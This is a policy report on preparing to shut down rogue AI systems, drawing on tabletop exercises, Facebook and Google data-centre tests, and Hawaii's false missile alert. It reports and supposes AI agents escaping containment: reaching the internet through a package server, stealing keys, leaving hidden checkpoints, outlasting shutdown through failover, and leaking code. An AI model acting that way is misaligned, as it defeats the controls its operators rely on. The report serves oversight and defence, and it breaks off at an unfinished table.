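RAND has used the same format for an AI-designed virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of the exercise with 119 participants, who gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance. They disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people trying to misuse them. Stopping a model in such an emergency might prevent further misuse, but it would do nothing about a virus that was already spreading.

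### A government against its own AI company

The exercises that came closest to testing a shutdown decision took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

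In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large numbers of cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the company that made it, so taking action would mean admitting a failure and damaging a company that the country considered strategically important. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and weights that anyone could download. The government then lost the influence it had had over the first model.

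Officials had no agreed definition of a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about whether they were in one. No one in government could check the developer's assessment of its own model, so they had to rely on it even though it might be biased. Shamir and colleagues reported that participants wanted thresholds agreed in advance, independent experts and a regular flow of information from developers. Some suggested using public funding and government contracts to get that information.

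A law like NC12 would have given these officials the power to act, but a minister might still hesitate to use it against a company the government had been promoting. Future exercises should keep this conflict of interest in the scenario, since several governments now fund their own AI companies and data centres.

### Proposals for better preparation

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They urged developers to write down how staff should escalate a problem and to test the procedure in regular exercises. They also wanted governments to consider compulsory incident reporting and to keep better track of computing resources. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources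 before anyone notices.

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on how well Britain was prepared for AI security incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure and misuse by malicious actors. The report set out a preparedness framework and proposed emergency powers, according to Whittaker in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The following year, Sobel's amendment took up the idea of emergency powers and added a duty to hold exercises.

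The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) made a similar case for a federal capacity to manage and contain major AI incidents. It considered the government's AI Action Plan ambitious but too general, and said the plan did not specify who had the authority to do what.

China has gone further in fitting AI into its existing emergency system. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Official guidelines published later that year sort generative AI incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. Such a scale would have helped the officials in the European exercises. However, Zhang and colleagues note that China's current rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

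The Chinese system divides an emergency into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues put exercises in the recovery phase, where companies, computing providers and government agencies would regularly rehearse past incidents and near misses. Staff would find it hard to dismiss these scenarios as far-fetched. But companies should hold their first exercise before a serious incident, so exercises belong in the prevention phase as well. Zhang and colleagues write little more about exercises because, in their own comparison, they focus more on fire-resistant buildings than on fire escapes.

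*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026) considers how a crisis could persuade governments to cooperate after years of failing to agree. The European exercises suggest that governments should not count on reaching agreement during the crisis itself. Negotiations were too slow once the simulated attacks had begun, so participants wanted international arrangements that they could activate quickly.

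### What developers do and promise

OpenAI is the only major developer that has confirmed holding exercises of this kind. A spokesperson said its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). Anthropic declined to comment. OpenAI has not published the scenarios, the participants or the results, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has practised stopping a model.

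Much of the planning Curi described is political. Executives at several companies expect a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack, to turn the public and Congress against them. They are preparing mainly by educating members of Congress, hoping to influence the laws that would follow. This is sensible for the companies, but it won't help an engineer stop a rogue agent.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 AI developers also promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks. Twelve had done so by December 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria, many adapted from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

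A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Much of the shortfall therefore doesn't reflect technical difficulty. Measures against loss of control were especially weak, and many companies described research they hoped to do rather than steps they would take. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including a pause in development, and left it unclear who would have the final say. A company needs to settle who has the final say before it can properly rehearse these decisions.

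These scores measure companies' written commitments, but companies may do more or less than they promise, and they can change their promises. Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy committed it to running exercises for incidents such as a pause in training or the theft of a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues reported that in February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. The company argued that pausing alone would not work while competitors carried on. This change makes practising a pause less useful.

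### The White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an AI safety accord with President Trump. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described it as a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. The accord is voluntary and also provides for oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

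The accord will help with emergencies only if the companies' internal controls cover them. A requirement to hold exercises would suit the accord well, because an auditor can learn more from watching and timing an exercise than from reading a policy.

Such a requirement could build on existing federal guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents. They cover staff readiness, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. None of the ten is devoted to exercises.

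NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition does not require anyone to be hurt, and it applies during training and testing. OpenAI's agents would have met it as soon as they used the package server to reach the internet, so meeting the definition would be a good trigger for an exercise and for a real response.

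### What a tabletop exercise can test

A tabletop exercise is good at exposing confusion between people. If the developer expects the cloud provider to stop an agent, but the cloud provider is waiting for the developer's written permission, the exercise will probably reveal this within an hour. It will probably reveal an out-of-date phone number just as quickly if the organisers make someone dial it. An exercise based on the alert of 27 June might well have led OpenAI to adopt its 30-minute pause rule before the attack rather than after it.

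In a discussion-based exercise, participants can only describe what they believe their equipment will do. For example, someone might announce that a job has stopped, and the exercise would continue without anyone discovering that recovery software had restarted the job in Ireland. OpenAI's staff could have discussed shutting down their research model without learning about the checkpoint that was found on 29 July.

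Exercises don't recreate the pressure of a real emergency either. Fotescu, an expert quoted in the Financial Times article *Nato narrowly beats Russia-style enemy in cyber attack simulation*, said that a game could not recreate the emotional strain that Ukrainians might face in wartime. In an AI emergency, an engineer who stops a training run wastes 200,000 dollars of computing time an hour and may have to justify the decision later. Stopping a simulated run has neither consequence.

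There is little direct evidence that tabletop exercises improve real responses. Large emergencies are rare and differ from one another, so researchers can seldom compare organisations that practised with similar ones that did not. Most evaluations instead rely on participants' reports of what they learned or how confident they feel, and confidence is weak evidence that a shutdown would work.

Past disasters suggest that exercises often identify the right problems, which governments then fail to fix. In July 2004 American officials rehearsed a response to Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the follow-up planning when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. Britain's Exercise Cygnus in 2016 showed that the country could not cope with a severe flu pandemic, but the government had not acted on many of the exercise's recommendations when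 Covid-19 arrived.

The exercises in both cases gave accurate warnings, so they weren't useless, but an exercise also needs a list of repairs, someone responsible for each one and a date for testing it again. A regulator that only checks whether an exercise took place, as it could under NC12, wouldn't know whether these were in place. US nuclear plants, by contrast, have to hold exercises that a federal regulator evaluates.

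### How to write a scenario

Organisers tend to write scenarios about dangers they have already thought of. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a technique used in aviation and other hazardous industries, can help them find others. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent that does research inside a company and might try to leak its code.

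The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing everyone and everything that can give an instruction, including managers, engineers and software, and the information each gets back. For every instruction, they ask whether it could cause harm if it is not given, is given wrongly, comes at the wrong time, or lasts for the wrong length of time. Finally, they work out how each failure could happen.

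One of Mylius's examples closely resembles what went wrong at OpenAI a year later. A security team detects an attempted leak but delays the shutdown because the company wants to finish an important research project. The team persuades itself that closer monitoring will be enough, and it lacks the authority to overrule the research managers. The agent then leaks the code. All the equipment works as designed, so a search for broken parts would not have found the problem.

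The same four questions work for a shutdown order:

- The order never reaches the operator because the only official with the phone number is on a plane.
- It names the wrong hall and cuts off a hospital.
- It arrives after failover has moved the agent to another country.
- The operator lifts it while copies of the agent are still hidden on other machines, or keeps it in place for a week after the danger has passed.

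Mylius suggests that companies share such scenarios with governments for tabletop exercises, and that the analysis could include regulators and computing providers. The work need not be expensive, since two engineers working part-time for five months in a trial at Google found defects in a service that, if fixed earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial concerned reliability, however, and an AI agent that evades control would be harder to analyse. A company might also hesitate to give officials a list of its weaknesses without a promise of confidentiality.

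### An illustrative exercise for a data centre

The following exercise is invented, and a regulator would need to adjust its assumed time limits after a few trials. It takes place at a shared data centre with a second site for failover. The tenants include a frontier developer and a hospital group. The organisers set aside 64 chips at the main site to run a harmless program that imitates a rogue agent. They give the program the same automatic restart, failover and network settings as a real job.

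The night staff know that an exercise will happen that month but not when. A government official plays the duty officer who sends the orders, and independent observers record the times. A safety officer can end the exercise if a real problem arises.

| Time | Event | Who has to act | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | The agent logs in to a server it has no permission to use | Developer's on-call engineer | Tries to pause the agent by 02:30 |
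| 02:30 | The pause fails, and the head of security doesn't answer the phone | Developer's deputy head of security | Alerts the operator and the government by 02:45 |
| 02:50 | A forged order arrives to close the whole site | Operator's duty manager | Rejects it by 03:00 |
| 03:00 | A genuine order arrives to stop the agent, and organisers rule email and office phones out of use | Operator's duty manager | Confirms the order through an out-of-band channel by 03:10 |
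| 03:10 | The operator passes on the order | Cloud provider's engineer | Stops every copy by 03:25, with no restart at either site by 04:25 |
| 03:30 | Organisers report that the agent may have left other programs running | Operator's network engineer | Blocks all traffic from the 64 chips by 03:45 without disturbing other tenants |
| 04:30 | The search for leftovers begins | Developer's security team | Finds 12 planted credentials and three hidden checkpoints by 08:30 |
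| 09:00 | A senior manager demands a restart because a customer is waiting | Person who approves restarts | Refuses until the developer has explained the cause and tested the fix |

The site would fail outright if the duty manager obeyed the forged order, if any copy of the agent restarted, or if the hospital group lost service. Missing a time limit would be less serious, but the companies would have to fix the cause and repeat that part within 30 days. The observers would give the regulator the actual times as well as the result, because the times would show improvement, such as a site taking 14 minutes to stop an agent one year and four minutes the next.

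Using 64 chips for eight hours would cost $1,024, at $2 for each of the 512 chip-hours. The staff would cost far more. The most expensive part might be the equipment for isolating 64 chips without affecting anyone else, but NC12 would arguably require that anyway.

A test on eight servers doesn't prove that the same people could stop a training run spread over several buildings. An operator could test that by using a halt that the developer has already planned, like those in Meta's Llama 3 run. The developer would send the instruction through the emergency channel instead of the usual one, and observers would check that every group of chips had stopped and stayed off. Since the run was going to stop anyway, the only training time lost would be the extra minutes the test took.

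Hosted models are harder to test this way because users notice. The operator would first have to move users' requests to another site, as Facebook has done when deliberately shutting down whole data centres. Hospitals and utilities should also practise switching to their fallback, ideally on a quiet day and with the original model still available in case the switch fails.

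## Facebook's data-centre shutdown tests and its 2021 outage

For more than a decade, Facebook has deliberately taken its own data centres out of service to check that its apps keep working without them. This practice helped it recover from the outage of 4 October 2021, when a maintenance command accidentally cut all its data centres off from one another and from the internet for about six hours. The tests are a useful model for live exercises at AI data centres, except that Facebook wants a stopped site's work to continue elsewhere, which a government stopping a dangerous AI system needs to prevent.

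### The first tests

In October 2012, Hurricane Sandy passed within 30 miles of one of Facebook's three major data centres and within a few hundred miles of another. Both survived, but the company was not prepared to lose either. It set up a team called Project Storm to find out what would happen if it lost one.

In 2014 Facebook shut down a whole region, its term for a group of neighbouring data-centre buildings, for a day. The apps stayed up, and Jay Parikh, then head of engineering, called the test "pretty boring", according to Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014). The first few tests had gone less well. In Sverdlik's *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers* (2016), Parikh recalled chaotic swings in traffic. His team also found that a data centre takes much longer to bring back than to take down.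 It wrote a runbook listing every step for doing both, and timed each step in every test. Parikh wouldn't postpone a test for a product launch, because a data centre could also fail during one.

It is unclear how much Facebook switched off in 2014. Parikh spoke of turning off tens of megawatts, but Meta (2023), as the company now calls itself, wrote that before 2022 it had disconnected working regions but never shut one down. Perhaps the servers in the 2014 test stayed on but idle, which would have made the region much easier to restart than if they had lost power.

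### How Facebook empties a data centre

Engineers "drain" a data centre by redirecting its work to healthy ones. Facebook does this with software called Maelstrom (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018). Simple web requests are the easiest to move, because any data centre can answer them. A messaging app keeps each user connected to a particular machine, so Maelstrom first sends new connections elsewhere and then breaks the old ones, which makes users' phones reconnect to another site. For a database, it has to make a copy in another data centre the main one.

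The order matters because services depend on one another. A web server may query dozens of other services to build a single page. If engineers moved those services first, each query would travel to a distant site and the page would load slowly. Maelstrom therefore moves the users' requests before the services behind them. The runbook for draining all user-facing traffic from one data centre had 79 tasks and 109 such dependencies. Maelstrom runs unrelated tasks at the same time.

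The software also moves traffic in steps, for example 20 per cent at a time, and checks after each step that the other data centres are handling the load. If a task takes unusually long compared with past runs, the software alerts a person. If a safety check fails, it stops and waits for someone to step in. This happened about once every several dozen tests.

Facebook ran several of these drain tests a week, at different times of day, each on a data centre it had not tested recently. Every three months it ran a tougher "storm" test, which also blocked the site's network connections and stopped data from being copied to or from it.

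The times below come from a real emergency in which Facebook emptied a whole data centre and later refilled it. The last column is calculated from the paper's estimates of how much longer the job would have taken if services had been handled one at a time.

| | With Maelstrom | One service at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Drain web traffic | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Drain all user-facing traffic | 40 minutes | 4.4 hours |
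| Drain everything | 110 minutes | 11.6 hours |
| Restore web traffic | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Restore everything | 2 hours | 11.2 hours |

Web traffic took five times as long to restore as to drain. Servers normally keep recently used data in a fast store called a cache, but after a drain the caches no longer hold the data users need. If all the users returned at once, their requests would overload the databases behind the caches. Restoring traffic also puts the whole load on one site, whereas draining spreads it over many.

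### What the tests broke

Facebook's first drain tests moved only web servers. They still took more than ten hours, with many interruptions, because engineers kept finding undocumented dependencies.

Restoring services in the wrong order also caused problems. In one test, engineers brought web traffic back after 55 minutes while a service it relied on was still drained. Errors continued until they restored that service at minute 375. They then added the missing dependency to the runbook. After a real network failure, a storage system copied the data it had missed at more than ten times its usual rate. This filled the network and delayed other services, so Facebook limited how much of the network each service could use during a recovery.

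The practice helped in real emergencies, and by 2018 the company had used Maelstrom in more than 100 of them. When cut cables reduced one data centre's link to the others by over 85 per cent, operators moved most user-facing traffic away in about 17 minutes and everything else within an hour and a half. In another case, a faulty setting crashed part of the search system in one data centre. Operators protected users by draining that service in seven minutes, while finding the cause took 20.

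### Turning off the servers

A drained data centre still has its servers running. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, had to prepare to turn them off as well, because a European grid operator might ask one of Meta's data centres to cut its power use by 50 to 100 per cent. Meta responded with exercises called Power Storms, in which engineers drain a region, tell every service to shut down cleanly, and then switch off all the servers. To restart, they bring back the management software first, then the services and their data, and finally the users.

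In the first version of the test, the management software also received the shutdown signal and switched itself off before it had finished stopping everything else. The same mistake in an AI emergency could leave a rogue agent running with no remote way to stop it, so the system that carries out a shutdown order has to shut down last.

A full-size Meta region has five or six buildings and uses up to 150 megawatts for its servers. At roughly 800 H100 chips per megawatt, that would power about 120,000 chips, so Meta's Power Storm tests are on the scale of a very large AI cluster. But the tests assume a few hours' warning, and a shutdown order might allow only minutes. In 2023, Meta still listed preparing to lose a region within minutes as future work.

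### Google's broader tests

Google's Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) programme dates from 2006, according to *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes a yearly event that lasted several days and involved hundreds of staff. Organisers broke live systems and barred important experts and managers from helping.

One test simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers took down a data centre, and some teams responded by moving their services to their own desktop computers. The organisers then disconnected the headquarters. The login system failed in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their machines. A system for approving business decisions moved to another site successfully, but everyone with the authority to approve them was in Mountain View.

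The exercises also exposed communication problems. In the first, only one person found the emergency plan and joined the right conference call. The next time, more than 100 people found the call, but the line held only 40. In a simulated power cut, staff at a data centre couldn't find the procedure for emergency purchases, so an employee offered to put a six-figure diesel bill on a personal credit card.

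A tabletop exercise might have revealed the missing approvers but probably not the 40-caller limit. Facebook's frequent drain tests would have revealed neither, because they are automated and mostly test software. An AI data centre needs frequent technical tests and an occasional exercise that includes managers, security guards and the person who signs for diesel.

### The outage of 4 October 2021

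Facebook (2021) published an account of the outage the next day. The outage began during routine work on the backbone, the private network that links the company's data centres. Someone ran a command to check available capacity, and it took down every backbone connection. An automatic safety tool should have blocked the command, but it had a bug.

A second safety feature then made the outage worse. Facebook runs its own DNS servers, which translate a name such as facebook.com into the numerical address of a machine. If one of these servers loses contact with the data centres, it stops sending other networks the routes they need to reach it. This makes sense when only one location has a fault, because users go to another. On 4 October every location lost contact at the same time, so all the DNS servers stopped sending routes and nobody could reach them, although they were still working.

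In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx describe what Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, observed during the outage. Cloudflare saw a burst of routing changes at about 15:40 UTC, and by 15:58 the routes to Facebook's DNS servers were gone. Apps and users kept retrying, which raised DNS queries for Facebook's sites to 30 times the usual level.

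Facebook's engineers could not get into the data centres remotely because both the normal network and the out-of-band network were down. Many of the tools they would have used to investigate also needed DNS, which was unavailable. Facebook did not explain why the out-of-band network failed. An explanation would have let other operators check theirs for the same weakness.

The company had to send people to its data centres. The buildings are hard to enter, and the routers inside are hard to alter even by hand, so arranging secure access took extra time. The engineers could confirm the fault and restore the backbone only after they had that access. Martinho and Strickx saw routing activity resume at around 21:00, and facebook.com was reachable again at 21:20. Richard (2022), in *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, put the outage at about six hours.

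Facebook still couldn't restore service to everyone at once. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed the caches. Engineers raised the load gradually, as they had done after many storm tests, and had no further system-wide failures.

The drills had therefore prepared Facebook well for the last part of the emergency but not for the first, because it had never simulated losing the whole backbone. Veeraraghavan and colleagues had written three years earlier that draining traffic to other sites assumes a disaster affects only a fraction of the company's infrastructure. In the outage, there was no healthy site to receive the traffic. Meta has since started tests that disconnect two regions at once, during which services switch off non-essential features to save capacity.

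Facebook thought better everyday security was worth a slower recovery. That is a reasonable choice for an AI data centre too, where strict controls help protect the weights. But the operator should know how many minutes those controls add. A live exercise could time how long an authorised engineer takes to get from a phone call at home to a locked router, with the building's network switched off.

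Facebook's servers lost their connections but still had power. A training run that fitted inside one data centre would probably have continued, and the engineers could not have stopped it remotely.

### Drills and shutdowns at AI companies

OpenAI had a similar lockout on 11 December 2024, when new monitoring software overloaded the system it uses to manage its computing clusters. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* reports that engineers found the cause within minutes but couldn't access the system to remove it. Full recovery took more than four hours, partly because many services tried to download what they needed at the same time. The company promised to build emergency access to the system and to hold regular exercises in rapidly replacing an entire cluster.

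Six months later, a routine software update disconnected a large number of OpenAI's chip servers from the network, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. OpenAI said it had lacked an emergency tool for reconnecting them and was planning regular recovery drills. This was a different tool from the one promised in December, so OpenAI hadn't necessarily broken its promise. But engineers again lost time because the fault blocked their usual way of fixing it.

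Meta was better prepared for a fault in its management software, which it seems to have suffered in March 2025. Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *(Almost) Fail & Tell*, describe how a bug made the software stop jobs that should have been running, including a database the software needed. The software then failed too, which blocked the normal repair. Engineers moved users to other sites and restarted the software with a separate recovery tool they had already built and tested. Meta now makes its teams practise with that tool, because real emergencies are too rare to keep them familiar with it.

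All of these drills practise restoring services. There is much less published evidence of AI companies rehearsing a stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can halt the output of any model running on its research computers within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time taken to reach the decision, which was the slow part in July.

An automatic stop can also fail. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model got around the limits on its internet access during training. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown did not happen, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A realistic live test could have revealed the fault beforehand.

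OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Facebook once hoped to fully automate its disaster response, but gave up because human judgement was too hard to turn into software. OpenAI's aim is more realistic, because stopping a research job is much simpler than relocating hundreds of services. The automatic system still needs a person ready to take over when it fails.

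Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down. Facebook's DNS servers followed a similar rule in 2021, and one fault made them all unreachable at once. The rule is sensible for research but would be riskier for a hosted model.

### Stopping an agent without moving it

Responding to a rogue AI agent with an ordinary drain could make the emergency worse, because the drain would send the agent's requests to copies of the model in other data centres, where it could continue its work. Veeraraghavan and colleagues recognised that if malicious data is crashing one data centre, moving the traffic will likewise spread the failure. Maelstrom therefore moves a little traffic first and checks the destination before moving more. This precaution would be poor protection against an agent, which might do nothing suspicious for the first few minutes.

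At a shared data centre, the operator should stop the agent before it moves anyone else:

1. Turn off automatic restart and failover for the agent at every site.
2. End its jobs and block new requests to the model.
3. Drain the other tenants to healthy sites.
4. Isolate the building or cut its power, if the agent may still be active.

If the operator drained everything first at Facebook's speed, the agent would have almost two extra hours. The third step is also risky because the agent may have hidden programs among another tenant's files, and the drain could move them too. The operator would have to weigh that risk against an outage for a hospital. It would be better to agree in advance which tenants may move before anyone has checked their systems.

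Facebook keeps spare capacity so that its other regions can take over from a lost one, but a developer is unlikely to keep 100,000 spare chips idle for a training run. Its engineers would instead save a checkpoint and stop the run, which should be faster than a drain because no users need to be moved.

An AI data centre may be harder to restart than a web service. Web traffic can return a fifth at a time, but an ordinary training run needs nearly all its chips before it can start, and they then all begin drawing full power together. Engineers could switch the machines on in stages and test them with small jobs first. Meta's design for 100,000 chips splits them into groups, which might also allow a restart one group at a time. A government that approves a restart should therefore expect it to take hours and shouldn't rush the operator.

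Cutting the power needs a separate live test. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) note that backup power kept data centres running in two recent events after they lost their grid connections. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to do it. An operator could partly address this by showing that it can stop its batteries and generators from supplying power when it cuts the grid connection.

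### What live tests would cost

A day-long test like Facebook's in 2014 would cost 4.8 million dollars on 100,000 chips at two dollars per chip-hour, or about 0.3 per cent of the chips' annual cost. Four tests a year of four hours each would cost 3.2 million dollars. Developers can evidently tolerate much longer interruptions, since Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks in 2026 and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks.

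The bigger drawback is the risk of breaking something. Google admitted that its tests had caused accidental outages and in some cases lost it money. It reduced the risk by having specialists review every test, preparing a way to reverse each one, and keeping a central team ready to intervene. It also exempted services that it already knew would fail, but it counted a service as passing only after the service had been tested.

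The operator of a shared data centre could treat its tenants in the same way, but it would have less power over them. Facebook can order its own teams to make their services movable, whereas the operator can only require this by contract, and a small hospital group may have no second site to move to. The operator could exempt the hospital group from the first live test, record the exemption as a failure, and set a deadline for arranging a fallback. Until the fallback was in place, the operator could not safely cut off the hospital group, and the regulator should know that before a minister orders the data centre to close.

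## Hawaii's false missile alert and the design of a government order channel

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a false official warning of an incoming ballistic missile. An officer at the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, which sends the state's emergency warnings, had mistaken a drill for an attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same systems.

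The officer who sent the false alert was authorised to do so and used the proper software, so a check on the sender's identity would not have prevented the mistake. A channel for ordering data centres to shut down would need safeguards against mistaken orders from authorised senders as well as forged orders.

### How a drill became an alert

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, sent investigators to Honolulu. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) presented their first findings less than three weeks after the alert.

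The agency regularly ran missile drills without warning the staff on duty. That morning the night supervisor decided to hold one at the eight o'clock shift change, because it would be hard to respond well then. The night supervisor mentioned this to the incoming day supervisor, who thought the drill was for the departing staff. When it began, the day supervisor was in the wrong place to oversee it.

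At 8:05 the night supervisor phoned the day shift and played a recording, pretending to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would confirm a real launch. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise". In between, it departed from the drill's script and used the wording of a live alert, including "this is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". The other two understood that it was a drill.

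The officer chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed the same question for both, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", and the officer clicked "yes". Nobody else had to approve the alert. The people in the room learned that the warning had reached the public when the officer's own phone sounded the alarm a minute later.

Nicole McGinnis, an FCC official, testified at an April 2018 hearing that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only the sender had misunderstood. She added that broadcasters and phone companies had no discretion to question an alert that might be wrong (Senate Commerce Committee, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, 2025).

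### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency recognised the mistake almost immediately. Its director told the governor at 8:09 and Pacific Command at 8:10, and staff cancelled the alert at 8:12. Cancelling stopped equipment from repeating the message, but it did not remove the warning from anyone's phone or notify people that it was false.

Nobody had prepared a correction. Staff phoned county officials and broadcasters, and at 8:20 they posted on Facebook and Twitter. The governor, delayed by a forgotten password, shared the Twitter post four minutes later. At 8:27 staff met to discuss which type of official message they could use for a correction. They called the federal emergency agency, FEMA, at 8:30, got through on the second attempt, and had its agreement 45 seconds later. An official then wrote the correction, which went out at 8:45.

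The agency took 20 minutes to get to the meeting and another 14 to write and send the message. A correction written in advance would have saved most of that time.

### What Hawaii changed

The agency now requires two authorised officers to approve every alert and test, and supervisors must know about drills in advance. It wrote a template for correcting false alerts, asked its software supplier to separate tests from live alerts more clearly, and suspended missile drills. It also set up a cancellation command that staff can trigger within seconds, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

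*All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), a review for the governor, found that some shifts had not required two people for a missile alert and that the software could not enforce such a rule. Enforcement matters because tired staff can skip a rule if nothing stops them. The choice of second person matters too. Civil Beat's *Hawaii Fires Man Who Sent Out False Missile Alert* (2018) reported that the officer who sent the alert had confused drills with real emergencies at least twice before, and that several colleagues had been uncomfortable having him in a two-person team.

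The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in correcting it. Investigators advised agencies not to use "this is not a drill" in practice messages, according to Civil Beat's *Botched Hawaii Missile Alert Prompts Advice On Alert Drills* (2018). NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018) lists other recommendations, including limiting who can edit drill messages and considering carefully whether to hold unannounced drills at all. Data centres should still hold unannounced drills, because they test the night staff under normal working conditions, but a supervisor who knows about the drill must be in the room.

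### Proving that an order is genuine

NC12 would require a secure channel in Britain but does not specify how an operator should recognise a forged order. A digital signature is the obvious method. An official holds a secret key, a long number that signing software combines with the order to produce a signature. The data-centre operator holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. The check fails if anyone changes a word of the order.

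Two officials should each hold a key, and the operator's equipment should reject any order with only one signature. This would enforce the two-person rule, which Hawaii's software could not do.

An attacker who recorded a genuine order could send it again six months later, and both signatures would still be valid. Each order therefore needs a unique number and an expiry time, and the equipment has to refuse any order whose number it has already received.

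Someone could also steal the keys, as agents did at OpenAI, so officials should keep them on separate devices that never connect to an office network. The operator's checking equipment should be equally isolated from the data centre. Before closing a whole site, the operator should also call the government back on a number already on file, because AI systems can imitate a minister's voice.

Exercise orders need to be signed with different keys from real orders, and the equipment should show them in a different colour. Hawaii's staff used the same login and screen for exercises and real alerts. The signed part of the message should include the word "exercise", because otherwise an attacker could add that word to a real order and the staff would ignore the order.

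A data centre needs someone on duty at all hours to receive an order. Staffing a post 168 hours a week takes at least five full-time employees, but large data centres already have night staff, so the main cost would be training them. Hawaii's warning centre was also open at all hours, and it failed during a shift change. Shifts should overlap at handover, with one named person in charge throughout. The government also needs two officials on call so that someone can sign an order at any hour.

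The order also needs a route that still works if attackers control the operator's network. A dedicated phone line and a satellite phone would provide two such routes, as long as neither relies on the building's computers or power. Operators should test both regularly, because a backup can fail with the main system, as Facebook's did in 2021.

### Repeating the order back

Power-grid operators have a simple way of catching misunderstandings. NERC's *COM-003-1 White Paper* (2012), from the body that writes reliability rules for the North American grid, describes it as three-part communication:

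1. The sender gives an instruction, such as to open a particular switch.
2. The receiver repeats it.
3. The sender confirms that the receiver has it right, or gives the instruction again.

The receiver can repeat some of the message in different words. But Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, the working rules of an electricity company in Washington State, requires staff to repeat the location, equipment and action exactly. A mistake in these details could send an engineer to the wrong switch, or to the wrong hall of a data centre.

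FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, a 2015 order from the US energy regulator, made the method mandatory and required training and yearly checks on whether staff follow it. The method might have helped in Hawaii. If the officer had repeated the missile report to the caller before sending the alert, the night supervisor would probably have realised that something was wrong.

Some in the industry objected, and one argued in comments collected by NERC (2013) that having to repeat an urgent instruction could make a fragile situation worse. This is a fair concern for someone with seconds to prevent a blackout. At a data centre, repeating an order adds less than a minute to a response that may take days if staff must find every copy of a rogue agent.

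The same objector noted that the proposed rule would require only one receiver to confirm an instruction sent to several people at once. One confirmation would not be enough in an AI emergency. If a government orders ten operators to stop an agent and only one replies, the agent may still be running at the other nine.

### One order from start to finish

In this invented example, an agent belonging to tenant 12 has escaped its developer's control. It runs in Hall 3 of a shared data centre, and a hospital group has its servers in Hall 4.

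| Time | Message | What it would catch |
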